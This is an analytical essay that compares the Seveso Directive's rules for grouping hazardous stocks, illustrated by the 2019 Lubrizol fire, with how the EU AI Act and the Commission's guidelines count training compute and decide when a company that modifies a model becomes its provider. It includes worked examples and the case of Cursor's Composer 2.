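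About 9,500 tonnes of products burned, roughly 5,250 on Lubrizol's site and 4,250 next door. *Incendie de l'usine Lubrizol* (Soulié and Bulant, 2020) reports that 1,600 tonnes of the products that burned next door belonged to Lubrizol. BARPI puts the figure at nearly 1,690 tonnes, and says that about half of the 8,000 tonnes stored in the warehouses before the fire were Lubrizol's. Nobody died, but the smoke plume was 22 kilometres long, soot fell up to 100 kilometres away, and the authorities restricted the sale of farm products in 216 municipalities.

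Lubrizol's factory was in the upper tier. *L'incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen* (Chevet, Homobono and colleagues, 2020), the government inspectors' report on the fire, attributes this status to the rule for adding up substances toxic to aquatic life. The factory had entered the upper tier in 2009 without increasing its capacity or changing its processes. This appears to be a real case in which the sum decided a site's tier.

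BARPI instead says the factory is in the lower tier because it exceeds several limits directly. It is probably wrong about the tier. Santé publique France's *The industrial fire in Rouen* also places the factory in the upper tier, and BARPI's own rating of the accident includes 584 tonnes of substances toxic to aquatic life, compared with an upper-tier limit of 200. But that figure also suggests that by 2019 the factory might have been in the upper tier even without the sum.

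The warehouses were under a much lighter French regime. NL Logistique had never had to produce a hazard study, the French document that analyses possible accidents and the measures against them. Its site had smoke detectors but no sprinklers, no water reserve and nothing to contain spilled liquids, and nobody was there at night. During the fire, dangerous liquids and firefighting water flowed downhill from the warehouses onto Lubrizol's site.

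Lubrizol did have to produce a hazard study. As Chevet and colleagues point out, the Seveso rules required it to consider both a fire spreading to its neighbours and one arriving from them, including from neighbours outside the Directive. This requirement was supposed to make up for the boundary, but the study considered neither risk for NL Logistique, the site next door.

The inspectors doubted that the study would have assessed the danger correctly even if it had included the warehouses. It allowed for a nearby fire making drums leak, but not for the fire also heating the leaking liquid and igniting it. The study put the probability of a major fire in one of Lubrizol's outdoor storage areas at 2.3 in 10,000 per year. The inspectors' quick estimate was more than 1 in 1,000.

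The study also underestimated how fire could spread between Lubrizol's own storage areas, where no company boundary was involved. Lubrizol had likewise based its reserve of 2,000 cubic metres of firefighting water on quickly putting out a fire in one building, but the firefighters needed more than 20,000. A wider boundary alone would therefore not have produced a good analysis.

Shortly before the fire, Lubrizol had been in talks to buy all or part of the warehouse site. If it had bought the warehouses and run them itself, they and their contents would probably have become part of its establishment. The establishment was already in the upper tier, so its tier would not have changed. But the warehouses would have come under much stricter rules, even if none of the drums had moved, because Lubrizol's safety report and the upper-tier inspections would have had to cover them.

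Adding the stocks together would have shown less of the fire risk than their weight suggests. Most of the liquids that burned had a flash point above 93°C, so they had to be heated above that temperature to give off enough vapour to ignite. The Directive counts liquids as flammable only if their flash point is 60°C or lower. Thousands of tonnes of fuel therefore added nothing to the sum for physical hazards on either side of the boundary, and moving the boundary would not have closed this gap in the categories.

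In September 2021 BARPI still could not determine which of the two sites the fire had started on. Lubrizol's *Company Statements* maintain that much of the evidence points to an origin outside its site. The origin makes little difference to the domino rule, because the fire must have spread from one site to the other in either case.

The inspectors recommended a programme of inspections covering Seveso sites and the sites next to them, including the possibility of domino effects in either direction. They did not ask for neighbouring stocks to be added together. They also proposed a separate class, with suitable rules, for warehouses that hold large quantities of combustible liquids. In September 2020 France amended its classification of warehouses and the general requirements for them.

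### Other ways to draw the boundary

The first Seveso directive, Directive 82/501/EEC of 1982, used distance as well as control. It added up the quantities in installations belonging to the same manufacturer if they were less than about 500 metres apart, or if they were farther apart but still close enough that one might make an accident at another worse.

Planning law in England and Wales has a similar rule. Under the Planning (Hazardous Substances) Act 1990, anyone who wants to keep a set quantity or more of a listed substance generally needs consent from the local authority. The quantity includes any of the substance on the land itself, and on other land or in structures within 500 metres that the same person controls.

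These rules can cover a company whose plants are close together but separate. Suppose a company has two plants 300 metres apart, each with 6 tonnes of chlorine, and another firm's factory between them holds 6 tonnes more. Under the present Seveso Directive, the company probably has two establishments with 6 tonnes each, unless shared infrastructure or activities connect them. Under both the 1982 directive and the British Act, its total would be 12 tonnes. Neither law would add the other firm's 6 tonnes, although that stock is closer to each plant than the plants are to each other. Both would also have left NL Logistique's warehouses out of Lubrizol's total.

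A fixed distance is easy to check, but the exact cutoff is arbitrary. Under the British rule, two stocks count together if they are 490 metres apart but not if they are 510 metres apart, whatever the substance. A cloud of toxic gas can travel much further than that, while many small fires would not spread half that far. The 1982 directive was more flexible because authorities could also group installations that were further apart if an accident at one could worsen an accident at another.

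In the United States, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies to a smaller unit than the site, namely a process that contains at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical. Connected vessels count as one process, and so do separate vessels close enough to be involved in the same release. For chlorine the threshold is 1,500 pounds, or about 680 kilograms, which is less than a tenth of the lower-tier limit in Europe.

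The American rule therefore covers many small installations that the Seveso Directive does not, but it can exclude a large total spread across a site. A factory with 600 kilograms of chlorine in each of twenty widely separated buildings has 12 tonnes, enough for the lower tier in Europe. In the United States, the buildings would be counted separately if no release could involve two of them, and each would be below the threshold.

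The better unit depends on what causes accidents. If the main concern is how much can escape at once, the American process is the more accurate unit, since tanks at opposite ends of a large site may never be involved in the same release. But someone has to judge in each case how far a release could spread, and the company has an interest in concluding that its vessels are far enough apart to be counted separately. If accidents mostly result from poor maintenance, training or management, the case for counting the whole site is stronger, because one operator's mistakes can affect every tank on it.

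## Which computation counts towards a model's training total?

The operator of a chemical site has to decide which tanks lie inside the establishment. An AI developer similarly has to decide which computation counts towards a model's training total, because it uses the same chips to train the model, test it, generate data for it and run unsuccessful experiments. Whether the model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk can depend on how much of this computation is counted.

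AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, this total includes computation for all activities and methods meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

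The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because training methods change too quickly, so it gives examples of what to include and exclude. It expects the list of exclusions to change.

### Two totals for the same model

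The annex gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only the operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters (essentially its weights). To judge whether a model has systemic risk, the provider uses the wider cumulative total.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train a small language model and another 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private training data for it. Together they come to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but only the first amount counts towards the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, so the model stays below it.

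The Commission does not explain why it uses two totals. The narrower total is easier to calculate, which helps the many small companies near the first threshold. The wider total follows recital 111, which concerns only models with systemic risk. The distinction also matters for the one-third criterion, which compares one amount of training compute with another.

### What the provider has to include

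Both totals include every operation that directly contributes to parameter updates, whether in pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The cumulative total also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible.

The computation used to generate rejected data also counts. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computation for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have selected those 10 without generating the others. However, the computation for a data generation experiment doesn't count if the experiment fails and the developer discards the results. If all 100 samples had been useless, the developer could have left out the computation for all of them.

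The guidelines do not specify where one experiment ends and the next begins. A developer might generate a million samples in ten batches, reject nine completely and keep part of the tenth. The developer could argue that the nine rejected batches were failed experiments, although they look much like the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example.

The cumulative total also includes the computation used to train any existing weights that the developer builds into the model, either by merging models or by using old weights as a starting point. Otherwise, a developer could take its own model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, train it with another 2 × 10^24, and report only the second amount. If merged models share part of their training, however, adding their totals could count the shared part twice.

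### What the provider can leave out

The annex lists six kinds of computation that need not count towards the cumulative total:

- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible. A developer may be unable to distinguish this data from everything else on the internet.
- Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and adversarial testing. It measures the model without improving it.
- Exploratory research and failed experiments. They improve the model only through what people learn from them.
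- Training the teacher model in distillation.
- Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.
- Recomputing activations, the intermediate results of a calculation. Developers often delete these to save memory and calculate them again when they need them.

The Commission gives reasons only for the first three. The reason for the last is probably that repeating a calculation adds nothing to the model, and counting the repeats would give two identical models different totals.

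*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably work out how much of the computation behind a teacher or auxiliary model ends up as improvement in the main one. Developers also often use models from other companies, which may not disclose their training compute. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but the views in it are those of four outside experts.

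The exclusion for teachers could leave a large amount of compute uncounted. A company might spend 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a teacher and then distil much of its ability into a student whose training takes less than a tenth as much compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve.

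Two other parts of the guidelines may narrow this gap. First, the exclusion covers training the teacher but not running it. In one form of distillation, the teacher processes the same text as the student and supplies a probability for each possible next word. A teacher with 400 billion parameters that did this for 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would use 2 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If this counted towards the student's total, a student with only 8 billion parameters would exceed the threshold for systemic risk. The annex does not discuss this case, but its general rule seems to include the teacher's calculations, and Erben and colleagues would also count them.

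The other is the European Commission's rule that whatever a provider develops from one large pretraining run is the same model. The guidelines mention distillation as a technique that makes models hard to tell apart, but they don't clearly settle whether a company's student is legally the same model as its teacher. If it is, the student has systemic risk whenever the teacher does, and if it is a new model, the teacher's training isn't counted in the student's total.

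The total excludes computation used to run the finished model. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that this leaves out an increasingly important source of capability, because a model can often do better by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computation for each answer. Erben and colleagues accept this exclusion because the companies that use a model decide how much computation to spend on running it, while the threshold is aimed at the developer.

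### Two ways to estimate the number

A provider can estimate its total from the hardware or from the model. The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak operations per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieve. One image model in the annex took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or 720 million chip-seconds. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

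The second formula works for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. The factor of six comes from two steps. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Generating text involves only the first step, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token, the figure used for the teacher above.

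The formula multiplies a model's size by the amount of training data, so a smaller model can have the larger total. The annex describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model is above the first threshold. Repeated data counts each time it is used, so a third developer that trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times must count about 10 trillion tokens.

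The European Commission offers this shortcut only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those active parameters. The shortcut also leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more detailed calculation.

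All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips can typically perform twice as many operations per second when they store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, so a provider using the hardware formula must use the peak speed for the number format it trained in. If the chips run for the same time at the same utilisation, switching to 8 bits doubles the total. Erben and colleagues support equal counting because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at different precisions.

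They are less consistent about models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. For one such design they suggest a factor as low as 0.16 instead of 6, derived from the energy each operation uses. Weighting operations by energy is hard to reconcile with counting them all alike.

Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. But the choice of method can change the result by more than the permitted error. Erben and colleagues compared 23 models and found that the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A provider could get 8 × 10^24 FLOP from one formula and 1.1 × 10^25 from the other, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

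The study therefore recommends reporting both estimates and using their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would be about 9.4 × 10^24 here. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation. Under its guidelines, the provider has to decide which estimate it believes, and it can't choose one just because it is lower.

### A model close to the threshold

Pretraining a dense language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would need about 46 days.

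The developer uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 0.5 × 10^24 for later training. The cumulative total is 8.8 × 10^24, or 88% of the threshold. With a 30% error in either direction, the true figure could be from about 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.14 × 10^25.

| In units of 10^24 FLOP | Synthetic data kept private | Synthetic data published |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.3 | 6.3 |
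| Generating synthetic data | 2.0 | not counted |
| Later training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cumulative total | **8.8** | **6.8** |
| Range with a 30% error | 6.2 to 11.4 | 4.8 to 8.8 |

Under the guidelines, providers should act on the estimate itself, so this provider does not have to notify the Commission yet. But Article 51 refers to the computation actually used, so the presumption of systemic risk would apply if a better measurement showed 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves it uncertain whether the actual figure is above the threshold.

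Generating samples that are later rejected can account for much of the total. If the developer kept only a tenth of the synthetic data and did not have to count the compute used to generate the rest, generation would add 0.2 × 10^24 instead of 2 × 10^24. The total would then be 7.0 × 10^24, and even a 30% error would not take it over the threshold.

Publishing the synthetic data similarly reduces the total to 6.8 × 10^24, although the model is the same. The reason for the exclusion doesn't apply well here, since a developer that generated the data knows what it is. Still, the wording covers all publicly accessible synthetic data, whoever made it. The annex does not specify whether the data must be public before training begins or the developer can publish it later to get below the threshold.

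Few developers may want to use this option, because it would give their competitors data that was expensive to produce. It could also fail in court, because Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation without an exception for public data, and the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice.

### What the outside experts would count

In doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues would count computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state, and exclude it otherwise.

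Under this test, the computation used to generate synthetic data doesn't count towards the total if the data could also train other models, whether it is private or public. The study treats generating such data as part of making a dataset, much like collecting human writing. According to the study, the computation behind each useful sample also varies widely, since one developer may keep a tenth of the generated answers and another a hundredth. The study also argues that there is no good reason to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

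In the worked example, the total would be 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP in either case, so the developer would gain nothing by publishing the data. The drawback, which the study acknowledges, is that recital 111 names synthetic data generation. The Commission's rule for private data is closer to the recital, but it gives developers an odd incentive to publish their data.

The study also suggests that providers don't need to track minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total. Later training is about 6% of the total in the worked example, so it could qualify. The 20% limit resembles the 2% exclusion in the Seveso rules, except that it applies to all the minor operations together instead of to each one.

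Erben and colleagues consider a 20% exemption reasonable because compute estimates are uncertain by about that much, and because compute thresholds are meant to separate models by factors of ten. These reasons are less convincing for a model close to a threshold. For a model at 10^25 FLOP, 20% is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as all the synthetic data in the example. The Commission's annex contains no such exemption.

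The experts would also raise the threshold for systemic risk to 10^26 FLOP, so that authorities could focus on roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. None of the doubts about the example would matter at that level. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

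### Do reinforcement-learning rollouts count?

A rollout is a model's attempt at a task during reinforcement learning. The computation then used to adjust the model's weights clearly counts. The annex does not mention the computation used to generate the rollout, which can be much larger.

The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to train on it. If only training counted, more than 99% of the computation would be left out. They would count both, because the games depended on how well the system played at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

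The answer is less obvious for language models that learn to reason. Their rollouts also depend on the current state of the model, so they seem to count under the study's second question. But a written solution to a mathematics problem can also help train other models, like the reusable synthetic data that the study excludes. Erben and colleagues do not resolve this, saying that developers have published too little about reasoning training for definitive guidance. Such training nevertheless took a significant share of the computation for DeepSeek's model R1, about 20% by the estimate they cite.

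The guidelines favour counting rollouts towards the cumulative total, because rollouts contribute to the model's capabilities and, if the developer keeps them private, closely resemble private synthetic data. The rule about rejected samples would then also cover failed rollouts.

Counting rollouts could change the status of the 70-billion-parameter model. Suppose its later training, 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP, consists of reinforcement learning. If the developer trains on every token the model generates, rollouts add only about 0.17 × 10^24 FLOP, since generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. If the developer trains on only one token in ten, rollouts add about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises the total from 8.8 × 10^24 to about 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

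The narrower total for ordinary models covers only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it is less clear whether rollouts belong in it. Erben and colleagues use almost the same words in their own definition, which includes self-play. But the Commission could also mean only the calculations that adjust the weights. A provider close to the 10^23 threshold would need to ask the AI Office or document which reading it chose.

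### Estimating before training and monitoring afterwards

The European Commission expects the provider to make its first estimate before the large pretraining run begins. The estimate should cover the cumulative total, including computation for planned data generation and later training.

If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it made the estimate, including any approximations. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model without a notification.

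Erben and colleagues considered several times for notification. Three to twelve months before training, a developer knows its maximum computing capacity but may still change the design. They prefer notification once the developer has fixed the configuration and committed the chips, usually between a few days and two weeks before the run. The estimate is reliable by then, but the authority has little time to prepare and there is no model to test yet.

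If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected computation throughout the model's life. Suppose the developer in the example releases its model at 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and later plans another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The new total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The two weeks would start when the developer knew the extra training would take the model over, possibly before that training began.

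A provider might object that recital 111 mentions only activities before deployment, and that this model is already on the market. The Commission's rule that later development belongs to the same model prevents a developer from releasing a model early and finishing its training afterwards, but it goes beyond the recital's wording. One way to reconcile the two is to treat each updated version as a new deployment.

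Continuous training makes it harder to decide when to notify, because there may be no single large run to plan for. Erben and colleagues suggest that in this case a provider should notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

The Commission can check a reported total by comparing the hardware and parameter estimates, or by working backwards from the electricity used. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold discrepancy as evidence that a provider had broken the rules. Cloud companies' records could provide another check, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from other governments. Hardware records show how busy the chips were, but not necessarily which technique they were running. If a provider ran data generation and a failed experiment on the same chips, the Commission would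 need the provider's documentation to tell which operations belonged in the total.

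## When does a company that modifies a model become its provider?

Assigning the training total is simple when one company has done all the training, but many companies start from somebody else's model. A medical software firm, for example, might download a general model, train it further on clinical texts and sell the result under its own name. The firm has done only part of the computation, and the AI Act does not specify whether that part is enough to make it a provider.

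### What the Act leaves open

Recital 97 mentions that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 adds that after a modification the provider's duties should cover only that modification. The provider can meet them, for instance, by adding details of the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. Neither the recitals nor the articles specify how large a modification must be to make a company the provider. Article 25 makes a company responsible when it substantially modifies someone else's product, but it applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. LexisNexis' *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* reports that policymakers developed the rules for models hastily, in the last weeks of the negotiations.

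The AI Act leaves it unclear whether a company that modifies a model can become a provider. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis from December 2025, Hacker and Holweg write that recital 109 could mean either that the original provider has limited duties after a modification, or that anyone who modifies a model may become the provider of the result. They consider the second reading much stronger, because the original provider often does not know about the modification, and because the recital refers to the value chain, which involves more than one company. Under the first reading, a company could also fine-tune a very capable model on hate speech, and neither that company nor the original provider would have to assess the result.

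*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) supports the same conclusion by combining recital 97 with the Act's definition of a provider, which covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. But this reasoning gives companies no numerical threshold. The law firm Freshfields expected case-by-case decisions, perhaps based on the effort behind a modification or on whether it changed the specifications in the model's documentation.

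### The Commission's test

The European Commission's guidelines fill the gap by treating a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, a change is significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The idea of a significant change comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

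Because the criterion is only indicative, a modification below a third could still be significant. The law firm Orrick makes this point in its commentary *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, says that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when they use more than a third. A company at 20% would conclude from the FAQ that it is not a provider. Under the guidelines it probably isn't, but it could be. The guidelines are the better authority because they contain the full test and the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

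The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion now. It adopted the criterion mainly for the future, as companies spend more compute on modifying models.

### Why the threshold is a fraction

The Commission uses a fraction because training compute grows with a model's size. Under the 6 × P × D formula for dense models, training a model with ten times as many parameters (P) on the same new texts takes ten times as much compute. With a fixed threshold, a firm could become the provider of a large model after a modest change, but could change a small model thoroughly without becoming its provider.

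Suppose one model has 7 billion parameters and another has 70 billion, and each learned from 15 trillion tokens. Their training took 6.3 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm now trains both on another trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP for the small model and 4.2 × 10^23 for the large one. A fixed threshold of 10^23 would catch only the work on the large model, yet each modification is 6.7% of its original. The number of parameters cancels out:

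(6 × P × new tokens) / (6 × P × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

For this kind of training, the firm becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For both models in the example, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens.

The Commission wanted to treat models equally regardless of their number of parameters. The fraction achieves this, but it still depends on how much data the original model was trained on. If the 70-billion-parameter model had been trained on only 2 trillion tokens, the same extra trillion would be 50% of the original, and the firm would become a provider for the same work. The Commission could defend this by arguing that a trillion tokens probably change a lightly trained model more, but it does not make that argument.

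Another of the Commission's reasons fits the fraction less well. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to have used a significant amount of data, which would justify requiring a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. But the need for a summary depends on the new data, not on how much data the original developer used. A firm that trained either model in the example on 4 trillion new tokens would reach only 27%, below the threshold, and would not have to publish a summary. That is more data than the 3.3 trillion tokens used to train one of the complete models in the Commission's annex.

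Reinforcement learning causes the opposite problem. It can use a lot of compute on a fairly small set of tasks, because the model attempts each task many times. A modifier could therefore cross the threshold with little new data to summarise.

### When the original's compute is unknown

If the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third is 10^24. A firm that modifies it using 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP (40%) meets the criterion, while one that uses 0.9 × 10^24 (30%) does not. In practice these cases may be hard to tell apart, because estimates of training compute only have to be accurate to within 30%. With an error that large in the original model's figure, a third of the true value could be anywhere between 0.7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^24, a range that includes both modifications.

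If a company that modifies a model cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces that figure with the threshold for the model's class. The limit is then a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

| Original model | Limit for the modification | Modification of 0.9 × 10^24 | Modification of 1.2 × 10^24 |
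|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, known to have used 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | below | **above** |
| Ordinary, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | **above** | **above** |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | below | below |

The 30% modification is below the limit if the firm knows the original model's training compute, but 27 times the limit if the firm has no way of finding out. The replacement limit is nearly always stricter than a third of the actual compute, because a general-purpose model has normally used at least 10^23 FLOP, or at least 10^25 if it has systemic risk. For example, if a model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of its compute is 2 × 10^25. A modifier that doesn't know this becomes a provider with a modification of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% of the original compute.

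Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to estimate the original model's training compute. For a dense model with open weights, they can do so from the parameter count, which anyone can see, and the number of training tokens, if it has been published. For a closed model, they may depend on the original provider. The European Commission lists the computational resources used among the information that providers document for the authorities, but not among the information for companies that build on the model. The AI Office can request the figure, but a modifier may have to negotiate with the provider for it.

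### What the new provider has to do

The modifier of an ordinary model has limited duties, in line with recital 109. Its technical documentation has to describe only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary have to cover only the data it used. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A modifier that releases its version under a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

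The consequences are much greater if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission, report how much compute triggered the notification, and take on all the extra duties for such models. In the notification, the modifier can argue that its version lacks the capabilities that create this risk, for instance because the modification has narrowed it to a single task.

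The guidelines do not limit these extra duties to the modification. The European Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. Testing a modification separately would also be hard, since the risks come from the whole model. But as a result, a firm at 34% has to assess the entire model, while a firm at 32% normally has no provider duties.

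Hacker and Holweg argue that a new provider should also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Member States must write into national law by December 2026. The company could then owe compensation for certain harm that its changes cause, such as injury or the loss of a consumer's data. The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability, so courts would have to decide whether a new provider is also a manufacturer.

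### Who has modified the model?

Many firms never hold the weights of the model they fine-tune. They use an API, which lets their software send data and requests to the original provider's computers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer prepares the data and the provider trains and hosts the new version on its infrastructure. The provider charges separate fees for training the model and for using it.

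The Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the original provider is the modifier. It suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, fine-tuning through an API is usually the original provider's modification, and the customer has no provider duties, however much compute it has paid for. The Seveso rules similarly count drums of hazardous substances towards the total of the firm that runs the warehouse, whoever owns the drums.

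Control over the weights may not settle every case. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has someone else develop a model and places it on the market under its own name. A customer that chooses the data, pays for the training and sells the result as its own product could fit that description. In a separate list of answers, the European Commission bases the decision on who has authority over the training, and would look at the contracts among other evidence.

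The one-third criterion does not apply when the original provider modifies its own model. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, later training by the original provider, or by another company on its behalf, never creates a new model, even if that training uses more compute than the large pretraining run and the provider gives the result a new name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, under the April 2025 draft a provider's own changes would instead have created a distinct model once they used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the threshold then proposed for general-purpose models.

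The European Commission says that developers constantly make small changes to models already on sale, and often market heavily retrained versions as new models. It has not found a good way to distinguish a changed model from a new one, so for now it treats all versions from one pretraining run as one model, to give providers legal certainty.

This difference between original providers and outsiders usually does little harm. The original provider already has duties and must keep its documentation up to date, so declaring a new model would not make another company responsible.

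Who modifies a model matters more for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that this transition may also cover versions released now. A provider could retrain such a model with 40% more compute, release it in December 2026 under a new name, and still have until August 2027. Another company that released the same modification on the same day would probably have duties immediately.

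### Objections to the criterion

Companies worry about who is responsible for a modification that uses less than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this, and infers that the original provider remains responsible even though it did not make the change. But modifiers below the threshold have no duty to tell the original provider about their changes. If nobody updates the documentation, companies that use the modified model may not learn about biases or risks introduced by the new data.

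Orrick recommends solving this by contract. An original provider could require its customers to report modifications, allow audits and cover any fines they cause. This may work for commercial models, but is much harder for open ones. The free and open-source exemption requires that anyone be free to modify and redistribute the model, so a provider that imposed such conditions could lose the exemption. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but a duty to report every modification would probably go beyond that.

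Hacker and Holweg object that compute alone is not enough to judge risk. Even brief fine-tuning can make a model behave much worse, and some changes involve no training, such as connecting the model to a collection of documents. They considered treating every fine-tuning as significant until tests showed otherwise, but thought this would burden small companies too much. They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a consequence scan, a structured check of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or the scan revealed a major risk.

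Under this test, a firm that connected a model to ordinary company files would normally have no provider duties, but a firm that connected it to a nuclear oversight agency's files probably would have them. Hacker and Holweg accept the high threshold of one third only because the scan would catch dangerous modifications below it.

The strongest argument for the Commission's approach is that companies can predict the outcome. Two firms might disagree about whether a risk is major, and each would have an interest in finding that its own risk is not. The final guidelines, issued after the draft that Hacker and Holweg discuss, also let the Commission treat a change in systemic risk as significant at any level of compute. But they don't require modifiers below the one-third compute threshold to look for such a change, so the Commission may learn of it only after something has gone wrong.

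Provider duties would not always address the risk the scan found. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a model fine-tuned on news reports generates false accusations of crime against a person. They would make the modifier a provider, but for a model without systemic risk, the duties would be documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, none of which directly prevents false accusations. The extra test is more useful for models with systemic risk, whose providers have to reduce the risks they find.

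They also argue that a company should become a provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's model, even if it does no training. Orrick likewise thinks responsibility may shift to a company that markets a modified model under its own name. This is doubtful for a model that is already available in the EU, because a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and must be the first to supply it there. The Commission does recognise one situation in which a company becomes a provider without training anything, which is when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company builds the model into a product and sells it there.

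### Cursor's Composer 2

A modifier can use far more than a third of the original model's training compute. In March 2026 the company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model in which users found references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from its base, Kimi K2.5, and the rest came from Cursor's own training.

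On these figures, Cursor used about three times the original model's compute, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would have stayed below the threshold only if Kimi had accounted for at least three quarters of the total compute. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same base, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total at 85%, or 5.7 times the original model's compute.

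The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Robinson's one-quarter figure as a share of pretraining compute, not of total compute. This reading seems less likely, since Cursor also did a great deal of reinforcement learning, but it would not change the result, because Cursor's additional pretraining alone would have used three times as much compute as Kimi's.

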